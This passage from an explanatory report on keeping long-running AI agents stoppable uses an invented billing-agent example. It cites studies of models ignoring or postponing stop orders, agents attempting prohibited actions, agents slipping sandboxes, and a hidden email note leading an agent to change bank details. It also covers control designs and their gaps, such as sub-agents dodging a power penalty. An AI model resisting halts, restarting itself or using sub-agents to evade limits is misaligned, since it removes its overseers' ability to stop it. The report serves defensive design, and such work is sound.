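The company probably doesn't know how often its agent would resist. Without caps, the chance of failure on day 180 could be anywhere from 36%, if the agent never resists, to 68%, if it always does. With caps, which keep q low, the range is only 8% to 12%, so misjudging the agent's motives affects the risk much less.

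The inputs can also affect one another. An agent that resists only when it expects to succeed, as in the threshold model, might have an a of 0.01 on day 1 and 0.5 on day 180. The chance of a failed interruption would then rise from 4% to 52%. An agent that persuades the director not to order a halt raises h, so the formula counts the failure as a missing order even though the agent caused it.

### What researchers have measured

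The best data on *a* come from *ShutdownMod*, which inserted stop orders into recorded software tasks. In 63,000 tests, seven models postponed, refused or ignored the order in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third. These models could verify who had sent the order. Without that option, one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 47.5% of tests on the third set. Both values of *a* in the billing example therefore resemble observed rates.

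But most models that failed to comply without verification just carried on with the task, without trying to defeat the halt. Their work would achieve nothing once the company had closed their accounts. Making models more obedient can also make them more likely to obey fake orders. Without verification, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine orders, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake orders that the researchers had hidden in its data.

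The tests give little support for a steady rise in non-compliance during a task. On one set of tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On another it peaked in the middle, and on the third it stayed about level. Start, middle and end here refer to the position of messages in a recording, so the results provide little evidence about months of work.

The closest evidence for q concerns prohibited actions in general. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, also separates an agent's attempts from the chance that its environment lets them succeed. In one study that Bouke cites, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, or about half of the runs with an attempt. In another, agents made attempts in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in only 3. Few studies allow this comparison, since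 only 11 of the 102 safety evaluations that Bouke reviewed scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones.

Bouke also describes an agent that tried to stop and couldn't. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 issued a command to abandon its task, but a configuration error prevented the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. The same kind of fault could keep a company from halting an agent, even one that cooperates.

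Estimates of h could be much higher than 0.25. In Perez's incident data, somebody used an available stop in 241 cases and nobody did in 340, which would put h at 59%. That is probably too high, because the database mainly records cases that ended in harm. In aviation, pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but according to a figure Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. If most of the landings they continue end safely, each one may make the next pilot more willing to continue.

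### The chance of failure and the harm it does

A failed interruption on day 1 might mean one more status report. By day 180 it could mean thousands of wrong invoices, so the expected harm grows much faster than the chance of failure. The harm also depends on how the interruption fails. Here are invented figures for day 180, without caps, for an agent that resists 1% of orders:

| How it fails | Chance | Average harm | Chance × harm |
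|---|---|---|---|
| The order comes late or never | 25% | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Passive failure | 11.25% | $200,000 | $22,500 |
| Successful resistance | 0.32% | $10 million | $32,000 |

Passive failure is about 35 times as likely as successful resistance but causes less expected harm, because a forgotten job usually does one thing, while an agent that defeats a halt can continue all its work. A company that considered only how likely each kind of failure is would give too little attention to resistance.

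### One order or many

The formula gives the chance that one order fails, but a longer project will probably need more orders. Suppose the company needs to interrupt the agent once a month for six months. If each order has a 4% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 22%. If the chance for each order instead rises in equal steps from 4% to 37% over the six months, the chance of at least one failure is 76%.

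Six separate one-month projects would together carry the same 22% risk if each began under day-1 conditions, so that risk isn't specific to long projects. The difference between 22% and 76% comes from what builds up during a single project.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines one reason that longer projects create more occasions to interrupt an agent. Agents sometimes break a safety rule they received many turns earlier, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5%. The paper also proves that if the chance of a violation at each step doesn't shrink fast enough, a violation eventually becomes almost certain.

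An agent can become safer with every step and still be almost certain to break a rule eventually. For example, if the chance of a violation at step n is 1/n, starting from step 2, the chance of reaching step N without one is exactly 1/N, which falls towards zero as N grows. If the chance at each step is 1/n² instead, the agent has a better than 50% chance of avoiding a violation, however long it runs.

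### Does the risk have to keep rising?

Access may level off if staff regularly withdraw some of the agent's credentials. Suppose they give the billing agent five new credentials a month. If they never withdraw any, it has 40 after eight months. If they withdraw half of its credentials every month, it never has more than 10, and if they withdraw a tenth, it stays below 50. In general, the total levels off at the number added each month divided by the share withdrawn.

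An agent's access may level off instead of continuing to grow, but that depends on somebody withdrawing access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found 44 incidents in which authority that users had given for one purpose gradually came to cover others. In 28 of these, agents carried earlier access into later activities. Even if access does level off, an agent that stays at 50 credentials remains as hard to cut off as it was when it reached 50.

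Staff may also get better at handling the agent. After several halts, they may know which jobs to check, which lowers m, and the director may recognise trouble sooner, which lowers h. But this requires practice and information. According to *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026), long-lived agents can end up with nobody clearly responsible for them, and the people who rely on them may lack access to logs and permission histories. Such an agent can keep producing output while becoming less reliable. Better substitutes would also lower h, at least when the company can switch to another agent.

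Another objection is that a capable model may not need months to accumulate access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with very little access and found the rest themselves. In 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the internet. Suppose q is already 0.5 on day 1. For an agent that resists half of all orders, the chance of failure on day 1 rises from 6% to 28%, while the chance on day 180 stays at 52%. Project length then matters less, but only because short projects are more dangerous. Late orders and passive failures still become more likely over time, since neither depends on the model's skill.

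Companies also let human employees keep broad access for years, usually without disaster. This shows that long-held access can be tolerable when other safeguards work, but agents currently have fewer of them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that existing access systems assume people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. Companies often require a second person to approve a sensitive action, and the paper warns that this protection is weaker when one AI agent checks another. Forgotten logins are also riskier with agents, because the login may belong to a job that runs every night, while a departed clerk's login normally sits idle. An agent can also make thousands of changes in the hour before anyone notices, far more than a clerk could.

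### How much does a good record show?

If the agent has stopped correctly every time, the company has some reason to trust it more, and how much more depends on the number of halts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains the usual standard. A clean record supports an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence if any higher rate would have produced such a record at most 5% of the time.

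| Halts without a failure | Failure rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | Up to 14% |
| 60 | Up to 5% |
| 299 | Up to 1% |

Few companies will halt one agent 299 times in nine months. The calculation also assumes that the halts are independent and equally difficult. If the billing company always tests on quiet mornings between batches, 20 successes are weak evidence that a halt would work at 10 p.m. in the middle of a batch. Halts in the second month also tested the agent when it had less access than it has now.

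Treating similar tests as independent can make software look far more reliable than it is (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). Software can be very likely to pass a long series of tests and still fail unacceptably often overall. A cautious assessor who begins with too little confidence in a system can eventually become less confident as successes accumulate, and in some cases a perfect record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). A long unbroken run of successes can suggest that each outcome depends on the one before, in which case the tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

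The record also needs enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs showing when software failed but not how can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. If the billing company's log entry is only "stopped", assessors may be unable to tell whether every job ended or the agent merely reported success.

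### Do many short runs avoid the problem?

The company could replace its nine-month agent with a new run every morning. Whether this helps depends on what each run inherits from the previous one. The table shows the chance that an interruption fails on day 180 for an agent that resists 1% of orders.

| Arrangement | h | m | q | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 37% |
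| Daily runs that share memory and accounts | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 37% |
| Daily runs with fresh memory and accounts | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 27% |
| The same, in a company that can still send invoices itself | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 4% |

Starting a new run each day doesn't change the risk if every run uses the same accounts. Giving each run fresh accounts and memory lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, but most of the increase since day 1 remains. This is because the clerks have gone and the company still depends on agents to send the invoices, whether it uses one agent throughout or 180 in turn.

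Splitting a task into several runs may also increase the risk that an agent goes out of scope. In Bouke's model, an agent makes repeated attempts until it finishes, stops safely or does something outside its permitted scope. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finishing the task, a 1% chance of going out of scope and no chance of stopping safely. One run of up to 100 attempts then has a 43% chance of going out of scope. With ten independent runs of up to ten attempts each, the chance that at least one goes out of scope is 62%, because finishing one run doesn't end the others. Bouke leaves open whether runs that share their findings behave like one longer run, since sharing might also help them finish or stop.

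*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that shared memory can make separate tasks riskier. The researchers gave office assistants a growing memory of ordinary work and tested them repeatedly with the same requests. Repeating the requests helps separate the effect of memory from changes in the work itself. When the researchers instead replayed one employee's mailbox from Enron, an energy company then approaching collapse, violations accumulated even for an assistant with no memory.

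When the requests stayed the same, violations caused by memory, such as revealing one patient's details to another, generally became more common as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, they reached 30% to 50% for the designs that searched memory most broadly, while a design that favoured recent material stayed at about 10% to 20%. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble. The upward trend generally remained when they shuffled the order of past tasks, which suggests that the amount of stored material mattered more than its sequence.

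Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that could run commands and read files. In all seven combinations of model and software they tried, the agents exposed passwords and other secrets more often as unrelated, harmless notes accumulated. No agent flagged the problem. These tests measured leaks rather than failed halts, but each leaked credential is another one the company may have to find and cancel.

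Shared memory can also preserve a mistake or a way around a rule. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that later sessions may treat a passing note as established knowledge. A note in the billing agent's memory that "finance approved write access" might remain after the approval has ended. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes an agent that found a way around the rules of its task despite an instruction not to use it. Its software saved the method, and later refinements made it more effective.

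The same can happen with shared systems, even if the agents have no memory. In the model by Sahoo and Shenk, one way of defeating a stop order takes two agents instead of three if a routine audit has already left a mark against the person who gave the order. A monitor that covers only the current episode would miss the audit that left the mark.

A company that uses short runs has to be able to halt the whole series. *Artificial Id* (2026) lists shutting down a single instance as a risk when an agent has copies, because the other copies keep running. If a finance director stops one night's billing run but leaves the schedule and the shared accounts in place, another run will start in the morning.

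## How can deployers limit an agent's access and resources?

A stopped billing run can start again the next morning because its accounts, budget and schedule are still in place. The company has to limit all three and enforce the limits where the agent can't change them, for example in the settings of the company's cloud account. Instructing the model isn't enough. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, points out that text an agent reads later can steer it away from its instructions. An agent that has been told to leave the payment system alone can still get into it if it has a login.

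### Giving the agent only what each task needs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the permissions their job requires. A deployer following this principle would not have given the agent the billing administrator role in the fifth week.

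Each service enforces this cap through its own permission settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five things these settings need to cover: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the action (such as the recipient or amount), how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. Companies often cover only the first, so an agent with permission to issue refunds can refund any amount to anyone.

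*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested strict limits on agents that do office work. seL4 is a small operating-system core. Its developers have proved mathematically that, in certain configurations, a program can change only what its permissions allow. The proof doesn't cover Alhindi's prototype, though the prototype uses the same permission mechanism. The test came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent a task, such as paying a bill, and hides an attacker's instruction in the data the agent reads.

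| | Agent can use every function | Agent can use only what the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Neither fall in completed tasks was statistically significant. But the comparison without attacks used only 37 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real fall of ten percentage points. Tasks sometimes failed because the model tried to use a function it didn't need and the system blocked it.

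In a second test, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that always carried out the attacker's instructions. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it could use every function, and in 67 when it had only the functions the task needed. This test comes closer to measuring the ability to resist, because the result doesn't depend on what a model is inclined to do. The attacks that still succeeded used functions the task required. With the real model, about half of these attacks sent money to the wrong recipient.

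These results are close to a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. A company starting a nine-month migration has no such solution to consult. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model could predict the permissions from a description of the task. The test covered 100 office tasks and 15 permissions, and riskier permissions added more to the total risk score. Limiting an agent to the permissions its department might need reduced that score by 28%, and adding the prediction for each task brought the total reduction to 84%.

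Together, the department limit and the predictions also removed at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks, well above the 10% that Noyan had set as the maximum for practical use. If the billing agent started 20 tasks a week, staff would have to fix four or five of these errors. Noyan scored the predictions against labels and didn't run any agents, so the study doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed. The method also needs a specific task description, because one as broad as "Migrate the billing system" would justify almost any permission.

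Alhindi's work also shows why a company should check its agents as a group. One system in the study has five agents that process supplier invoices. Alhindi applied Meta's "Rule of Two", a guideline under which an agent should do at most two of three things: read text from outsiders, see private data, and change something. Each agent followed the rule, but the group broke it because text from a supplier's email could pass from one agent to the next. In 7 of 40 runs, a note hidden in an email led the coordinating agent to change a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with an ordinary program that extracts only the invoice details, and no bank details were changed this way in 40 runs. The check relies on permissions that stay fixed once the system starts, so it wouldn't suit agents that create other agents while running.

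### Making access end by default

Even narrow permissions stay in place after a task ends if everyone forgets to withdraw them. Deployers can instead grant access that expires at a set time unless someone other than the agent renews it.

Suppose the company halts the agent while it holds 40 credentials, and staff have a 2% chance of overlooking each one. The table compares standing credentials, which keep working if overlooked until someone finds them 90 days later, with tokens that last an hour.

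| | Standing credentials | One-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of overlooking at least one | 55% | 55% |
| Average number overlooked | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| How long an overlooked one still works | 90 days | At most 1 hour, 30 minutes on average |
| Average leftover access | 1,728 credential-hours | 0.4 credential-hours |

Staff make the same number of mistakes in both columns, but one-hour tokens eliminate almost all of the leftover access. They also make the halt simpler, because the company can stop the issuing service from renewing tokens, and all of that service's tokens will expire within an hour, including any that nobody listed.

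An agent can still send thousands of notices in an hour, so tokens for the most dangerous permissions need to expire sooner. Expiry also won't stop a job that another system has already accepted, unless that system checks the token again when the job runs.

Giving the agent expiring tokens doesn't limit its use of credentials that belong to someone else. The payment key that the agent found in an old log file keeps working until its owner cancels it. To limit what the agent can do with credentials it finds, the company has to put its other programs on expiring access too. Silverlock also recommends tokens that work only together with a second key, so a token copied from a log file is useless by itself. The agent program holds the second key and never passes it to the model.

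### Renewals, and jobs that break

With 40 one-hour tokens, the company needs 960 renewals a day. No person can approve that many, so software has to, and whether the cap works depends on how that software approves renewals. If the agent can renew its own token at will, the expiry doesn't limit how long it has access. A one-hour token renewed 2,000 times lasts 83 days, which is standing access by the definition above.

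Silverlock's solution is to set an expiry time for the task as well as for the token. The token can renew automatically while the task is open, but each renewal checks the original limits and can't extend the task. At the billing company, a task might last a week, after which the project lead has to approve another. If staff close the task but forget to revoke a token, access lasts at most another hour. If they forget to close the task, access lasts until the week is up.

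The weekly approval can also fail, because a project lead who sees the same eight requests every Monday may start approving them without reading. Silverlock suggests using records of what each agent did to propose which permissions to withdraw, and leaving the decision to a person. Those records need careful interpretation, because a permission unused for months may be there for a rare emergency.

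Expiry also causes failures. Suppose the agent needs 200 minutes to move a batch of 4,000 customers, at 20 a minute. A one-hour token that doesn't renew will expire after 1,200 have moved, leaving 2,800 in the old system. The company would do better to split the batch into ten parts of 400 customers, each taking 20 minutes, than to issue a longer token. Each part should start only if the token has at least 20 minutes left. Splitting the batch also makes an ordinary halt easier, since staff can let the current part finish and won't have to repair a half-moved batch.

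Expiring permissions are harder to use for jobs that run infrequently. A quarterly job may fail because its permission lapsed weeks earlier, and deployers will naturally want to replace it with one that lasts ten years. If the job has an owner, warning them a few days before the permission ends would avoid most of these failures.

### Separating the right to run from the right to restart

Deployers can withhold permission to create accounts, start servers or restart itself, since an agent seldom needs these to do its work. Saltzer and Schroeder called a related principle separation of privilege and compared it to a lock that needs two keys. Alhindi's invoice team follows this principle by letting one agent approve payments and another make them.

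The permission to restart workloads is the most important one to separate if a halt is to hold. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, ten groups of agents could defeat a stop order, and all ten include the agent that keeps services available, because no other agent can restart a workload. Blocking restarts stops all ten groups, regardless of the lasting effects of earlier actions.

In one sequence from the model, officials notice that the workload is running again and stop it a second time, but the agents still have permission to create and start another copy. To keep the workload stopped, deployers have to block new copies, require proof of who is asking for a restart, and refuse restarts when the system that checks them is down.

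At the billing company, the cloud account's administrators could hold the restart permission. A program that crashes at 3 a.m. would then stay down until someone arrives at 8. Two such crashes a month would lose ten hours out of 720, or 1.4% of the agent's running time.

The separation fails if the agent can edit a script that the administrators' software runs automatically, because the agent then has, in effect, the administrators' permissions. So the company has to check everything the agent can change as well as everything it can log in to.

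### Ceilings on spending and sub-agents

The billing agent's spending limit resets on the first of each month, so a limit of $5,000 allows it to spend $45,000 over nine months without anyone making another decision. With a cumulative ceiling of $20,000, somebody would have to decide whether the project should continue once the agent had spent that much. The model provider and the cloud operator enforce these ceilings, and only the finance director should be able to raise them.

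A spending limit takes effect only after the spending is reported. If an agent can spend $100 an hour and the cloud operator's figures arrive six hours late, the agent can exceed its limit by $600. A small prepaid balance works better for model use, because the provider stops serving requests when the balance runs out.

Limits on individual agents are easy to get around by accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed work to other agents before their own budgets ran out. Silverlock treats an agent and everything it starts as one task with one set of limits. Alhindi's system goes further for processor time by counting a shared tool's work against the allowance of the agent that called it, so one agent can't use up another's.

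Limits on the number of sub-agents have similar gaps. A limit of three at a time still allows 432 a day if each runs for ten minutes. If the agent and every sub-agent can each start three, there can be 39 sub-agents after three rounds (3 + 9 + 27). The company needs a limit on the daily total and a rule that sub-agents can't start others.

### Listing everything the agent creates

The other caps depend on an inventory of the agent's accounts and tokens, although the inventory doesn't restrict the agent directly. The agent's own notes aren't a reliable source for this inventory, so the service that creates an account or token should first record it, along with its owner, purpose and end date.

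Even a complete list of permissions can be too long for a person to review. The file that describes every permission in Alhindi's five-agent invoice system has 60,207 lines. A program can still search it for dangerous combinations.

More often, the list will be incomplete, because some accounts are with other firms and some keys came from old files. The company can estimate how many it is missing by searching twice in different ways, a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the login records show 30 credentials, and a separate scan of scripts and bills finds 20, of which 15 are also in the login records. The scan found half of the credentials on the first list. If it also found half of all credentials, the total is:

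30 × 20 / 15 = 40

The two searches together found 35 credentials, which leaves an estimated five or so that both missed. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. A credential that is hard to find one way is often hard to find another way, so the number missed is probably higher.

### Replacing the agent on a schedule

The remaining cap limits how long any one instance can accumulate access and resources. For example, the company could close the agent's accounts once a month, delete its working memory and start a fresh instance with new accounts and a set of written notes. If the agent comes across six stray keys in eight months, an instance that lasts one month would find fewer than one on average.

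The project lead enforces the schedule for replacing the agent, and the notes passed to the new instance are the weak point. If they include everything from the old memory, the new instance starts with the same forgotten keys and outdated approvals, and the replacement achieves little. It is safer to keep the notes short, have a person read them and have a program scan them for passwords, but short notes can leave out something important, such as the reason for a manual correction. The old instance also has to be fully off before the new one starts, or two agents will be working on the same accounts.

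The evidence for this cap is mostly indirect. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that agents leaked more secrets as their notes piled up, which suggests that clearing the notes would help. Their experiments didn't include handing work over to a new instance, so they don't show how much useful knowledge a company would lose with each handover.

### A one-page policy for the billing project

Here is how the billing company might have combined these caps on day 1. The numbers are invented.

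| Cap | Rule | Who enforces it | What it would have blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | One role per task. Refunds up to $100 each and $2,000 a day | Billing system | The administrator role in week 5 |
| Expiry | Tokens last 1 hour, or 10 minutes for payments. Tasks last 7 days unless the project lead renews them | Company login service | The nightly check that outlived its trial in month 4 |
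| Separation | The agent can't create accounts or tokens, start servers or restart itself | Billing and cloud administrators | The token in the nightly script in month 2, and automatic server replacement |
| Sub-agents | Up to 5 at once and 50 a day, each with its own read-only token. They can't start others | Company login service | The write access that sub-agents inherited in month 3 |
| Spending | Model balance of up to $500. Project total of $20,000 unless the finance director raises it | Model provider, cloud operator and finance director | Months of rising costs that nobody reviewed |
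| Inventory | A weekly comparison of login records, bills and a scan for keys. Staff deal with anything unlisted within a day | Security team | Lasting use of the outside testing account and the payment key in the old log file |
| Replacement | A new instance with new accounts every month, working from ten pages of notes | Project lead | Leftovers that the other caps missed |

An agent that spends $10 an hour can run on a $500 model balance for at most 50 hours after the finance department stops paying, down from 300 hours.

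The policy would also reduce the number of credentials to withdraw. Suppose that in the eighth month the agent has eight permissions for tasks open that week, none it created itself, and one stray key that the last scan missed. If each has a 2% chance of being overlooked, the chance of missing at least one falls from 55% to 17%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the stray key because, unlike the eight permissions, it wouldn't lapse within the hour.

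These measures would take the company's staff about 20 hours a month if the weekly renewals take 40 minutes, the inventory two hours and the monthly replacement a day. The agent would also wait more often for permission, and Noyan's results suggest that these delays could be a bigger drawback than the staff time.

The agent can still make mistakes within the policy. An agent that may issue refunds of $100 can issue 20 wrong ones a day. The caps can also weaken if a busy finance director grants one exception after another. Exceptions are a form of access, so they should expire too.

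### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has made access depend on continued approval at a large scale. Its *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads what the research model is writing and doing. If it finds a problem, it can alert staff or pause the job itself.
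2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The last step causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of rechecking them for every request. In effect, each job has a token that lasts at most 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay further.

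If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs lose their permission until it is working again. A research laboratory can accept this, since an outage mostly delays its work. At the billing company, with the same design, a fault in one service could stop the invoices.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring model decides to stop the job. During the July incident, five and a half hours passed between an alert about OpenAI's own systems and the first steps to stop the tests. A faster halt would have barely shortened that delay, although automatic pausing might have shortened it more. Control Room also acts only on the model's output, so it wouldn't have cancelled the 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

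OpenAI also limits access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's customers can't use Control Room, which covers research jobs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate procedures for its public products. Customers still have to rely on their own accounts and servers to halt an agent.

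### Standards are still at an early stage

Companies do not yet have an official standard for agent access to copy. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked companies how they use agents, which standards they apply, and how they identify agents and control what they may do. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses and plans a project to demonstrate workable designs.

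By mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, summarized the comments, but NIST was still asking for help deciding the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence" and replaces the "AI" of the original title.) The parts a company needs already exist, though. Silverlock's design uses published standards for issuing narrow tokens and tying them to a second key. Those standards lack a shared way to describe a task and its limits.

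Researchers also haven't agreed on how to compare designs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should report the attacks a design prevents, the actions it wrongly refuses, the delays it causes and the burden it puts on users. Alhindi measured attacks and completed tasks but not delays, while Noyan measured refused permissions but not completed tasks. So the two results can't show which approach would cause the billing company fewer problems.

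### Training agents to avoid gaining power

Developers can also try to train an agent to use less access. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, penalised a small language model for using more authority than its task required. In a follow-up with 400 tasks, the training reduced the rate of this overuse by 7 percentage points while the model kept its earlier abilities. They present the training as a supplement to permission checks.

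An older and more general idea is attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020). It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own, in either direction. The agent's reward for taking action a in situation s becomes:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

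R is the ordinary reward for the task. Q_i is how well the agent could do at some other goal i from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The sums run over a set of these other goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the billing agent could create a permanent administrator token that would save it some work, worth 0.5. The set contains two other goals. The token leaves the first at 10 but raises the second from 10 to 16, so the penalty is λ × 6/20, or 0.3λ. If λ is 1, the token is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the agent creates it, but if λ is 2, the token is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the agent doesn't create it.

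The same penalty discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve very little of any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases all the Q values. In a small grid world, Turner and colleagues' agent left its off-switch alone, but a version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested the method in SafeLife, a larger game in which an agent can easily destroy patterns it has no reason to touch. A single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many of these side effects while the agent still completed its task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related method that rewards an agent for staying able to do other tasks people might give it later.

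The method has known weaknesses. The right value of λ depends on the task, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. The method also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is false for an agent halfway through moving a customer. Stuart Armstrong showed in *Attainable Utility Has a Subagent Problem* (2020) that an agent could build a second agent to act for it. The penalty measures only what the first agent could achieve, so the second can gain power while the first appears unchanged. This is a serious gap for agents that routinely start sub-agents.

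The penalty also applies only once, when the agent gains the ability. After that, the agent would still have the token if it did nothing, so keeping it adds no further penalty. In a nine-month project, a patient agent might accept one penalty in exchange for months of extra access.

The penalty also doesn't cover access that the agent would get whatever it did. If an administrator decides to give the agent a broader role, it will have that role whether it acts or does nothing, so the two Q values are the same. The penalty might discourage the agent from asking for the role. But staff gave the billing agent 22 of its 40 credentials, and this kind of training would have made no difference to any they gave without a request.

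## How can an organisation stay able to do without its agent?

An agent with tightly limited access can still be too expensive to stop. If the billing company no longer has its clerks, stopping the agent also stops the invoices. So the company also needs a numerical limit on how much it depends on the agent, set on day 1.

### Setting a maximum stopping cost

A halt makes sense when the probability of harm exceeds S/H, the stopping cost divided by the harm. To set a cap, the company first decides how small a suspicion should justify a halt. If that probability is p\*, the highest stopping cost it can accept is:

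S(max) = p\* × H

If a 5% suspicion of $10 million in harm should be enough, the stopping cost has to stay below $500,000. Without a cap, it reached $3 million in the eighth month. Here is how the company might have kept each part down, again with invented figures:

| Source of the cost | Month 8, no cap | What the company does | Month 8, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what only the agent knows | $400,000 | Records the reason for every correction | $100,000 |
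| Getting people to do the work again | $600,000 | Keeps two clerks sending invoices | $150,000 |
| Repairing systems that rely on the agent | $500,000 | Keeps another source for reports and customer summaries | $100,000 |
| Dealing with half-finished changes | $1,500,000 | Moves customers in small groups | $100,000 |
| Total | $3,000,000 | | $450,000 |

The director can now justify a halt on a suspicion of 4.5% instead of 30%.

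Somebody has to update the estimate every month, and going over the cap needs a consequence. For example, the organisation might give the agent no new duties and move no more clerks to other jobs until the estimate falls below $500,000. The manager who saves money by moving the clerks shouldn't make the estimate.

The company also has to decide how much service it needs during a halt. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum service running when their AI stops, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. Two of the company's original five clerks might manage 24,000 of the 60,000 monthly invoices, which could bring in most of the revenue if they start with the largest accounts.

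### Records, staff and a substitute

The company should keep the agent's records where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them. Perez recommends that institutions also keep offline copies and test whether they can restore them. A protected record can still be incomplete, so a clerk could pick 20 corrections a month and try to explain each one from the record alone. If a tenth of all corrections lack a usable explanation, the clerk has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one of them each month.

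The two clerks need to send real invoices every month, because watching the agent do it isn't practice. They also need to work in both systems, because skill with the old one becomes less useful as customers move to the new one, and useless once the company shuts the old one down.

A substitute might be a contractor or an agent from another provider. The company should count on the substitute only after it has completed a billing run from the records alone. The substitute should start only when the person who ordered the halt approves, since an automatic replacement could continue the work the halt was meant to stop.

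### Safe points and delays

Railways have had to decide where a train should stop in an emergency. On current trains, as Perez describes, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to a platform where people can get off safely.

The billing agent has a similar safe point at the end of each 400-customer group, so the next one is never more than 20 minutes away.

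Sometimes 20 minutes is too long to wait, so the billing company needs one order that lets the agent finish its current group and another that stops it at once. Escalators similarly have a gradual stop for ordinary use and an immediate stop, which can throw riders off balance, for emergencies.

Delaying actions that are hard to reverse gives staff time to catch mistakes. Suppose an agent writes 500 customer notices an hour, and a fault begins three hours before the agent is halted. Without a delay, 1,500 wrong notices have gone out by then. If the mail system holds each notice for two hours, only 500 have gone out, and staff can cancel the other 1,000. Perez recommends delays like this for transfers, deletions and messages, but only where the possible harm justifies them and waiting isn't itself dangerous. The mail system shouldn't hold a fraud alert for two hours, for example.

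If the mail system releases queued notices automatically, the 1,000 wrong ones will still go out after the agent has stopped. The halt therefore also has to freeze the queue until a person releases it. Victorian railways had a similar default. Crews put small explosive charges on the track to warn approaching trains, and under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who set one off and then saw no further signal had to assume danger.

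### Lessons from process plants

A refinery holds material under pressure, at high temperature or mid-reaction, so an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore set the shutdown sequence in advance. If operators don't respond to an alarm, sensors and automatic valves bring the plant to a defined safe state. If that fails, relief valves and containment provide further protection.

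A sequence for the billing agent might look like this:

1. Block new jobs, sub-agents and restarts.
2. Freeze outgoing payments and messages.
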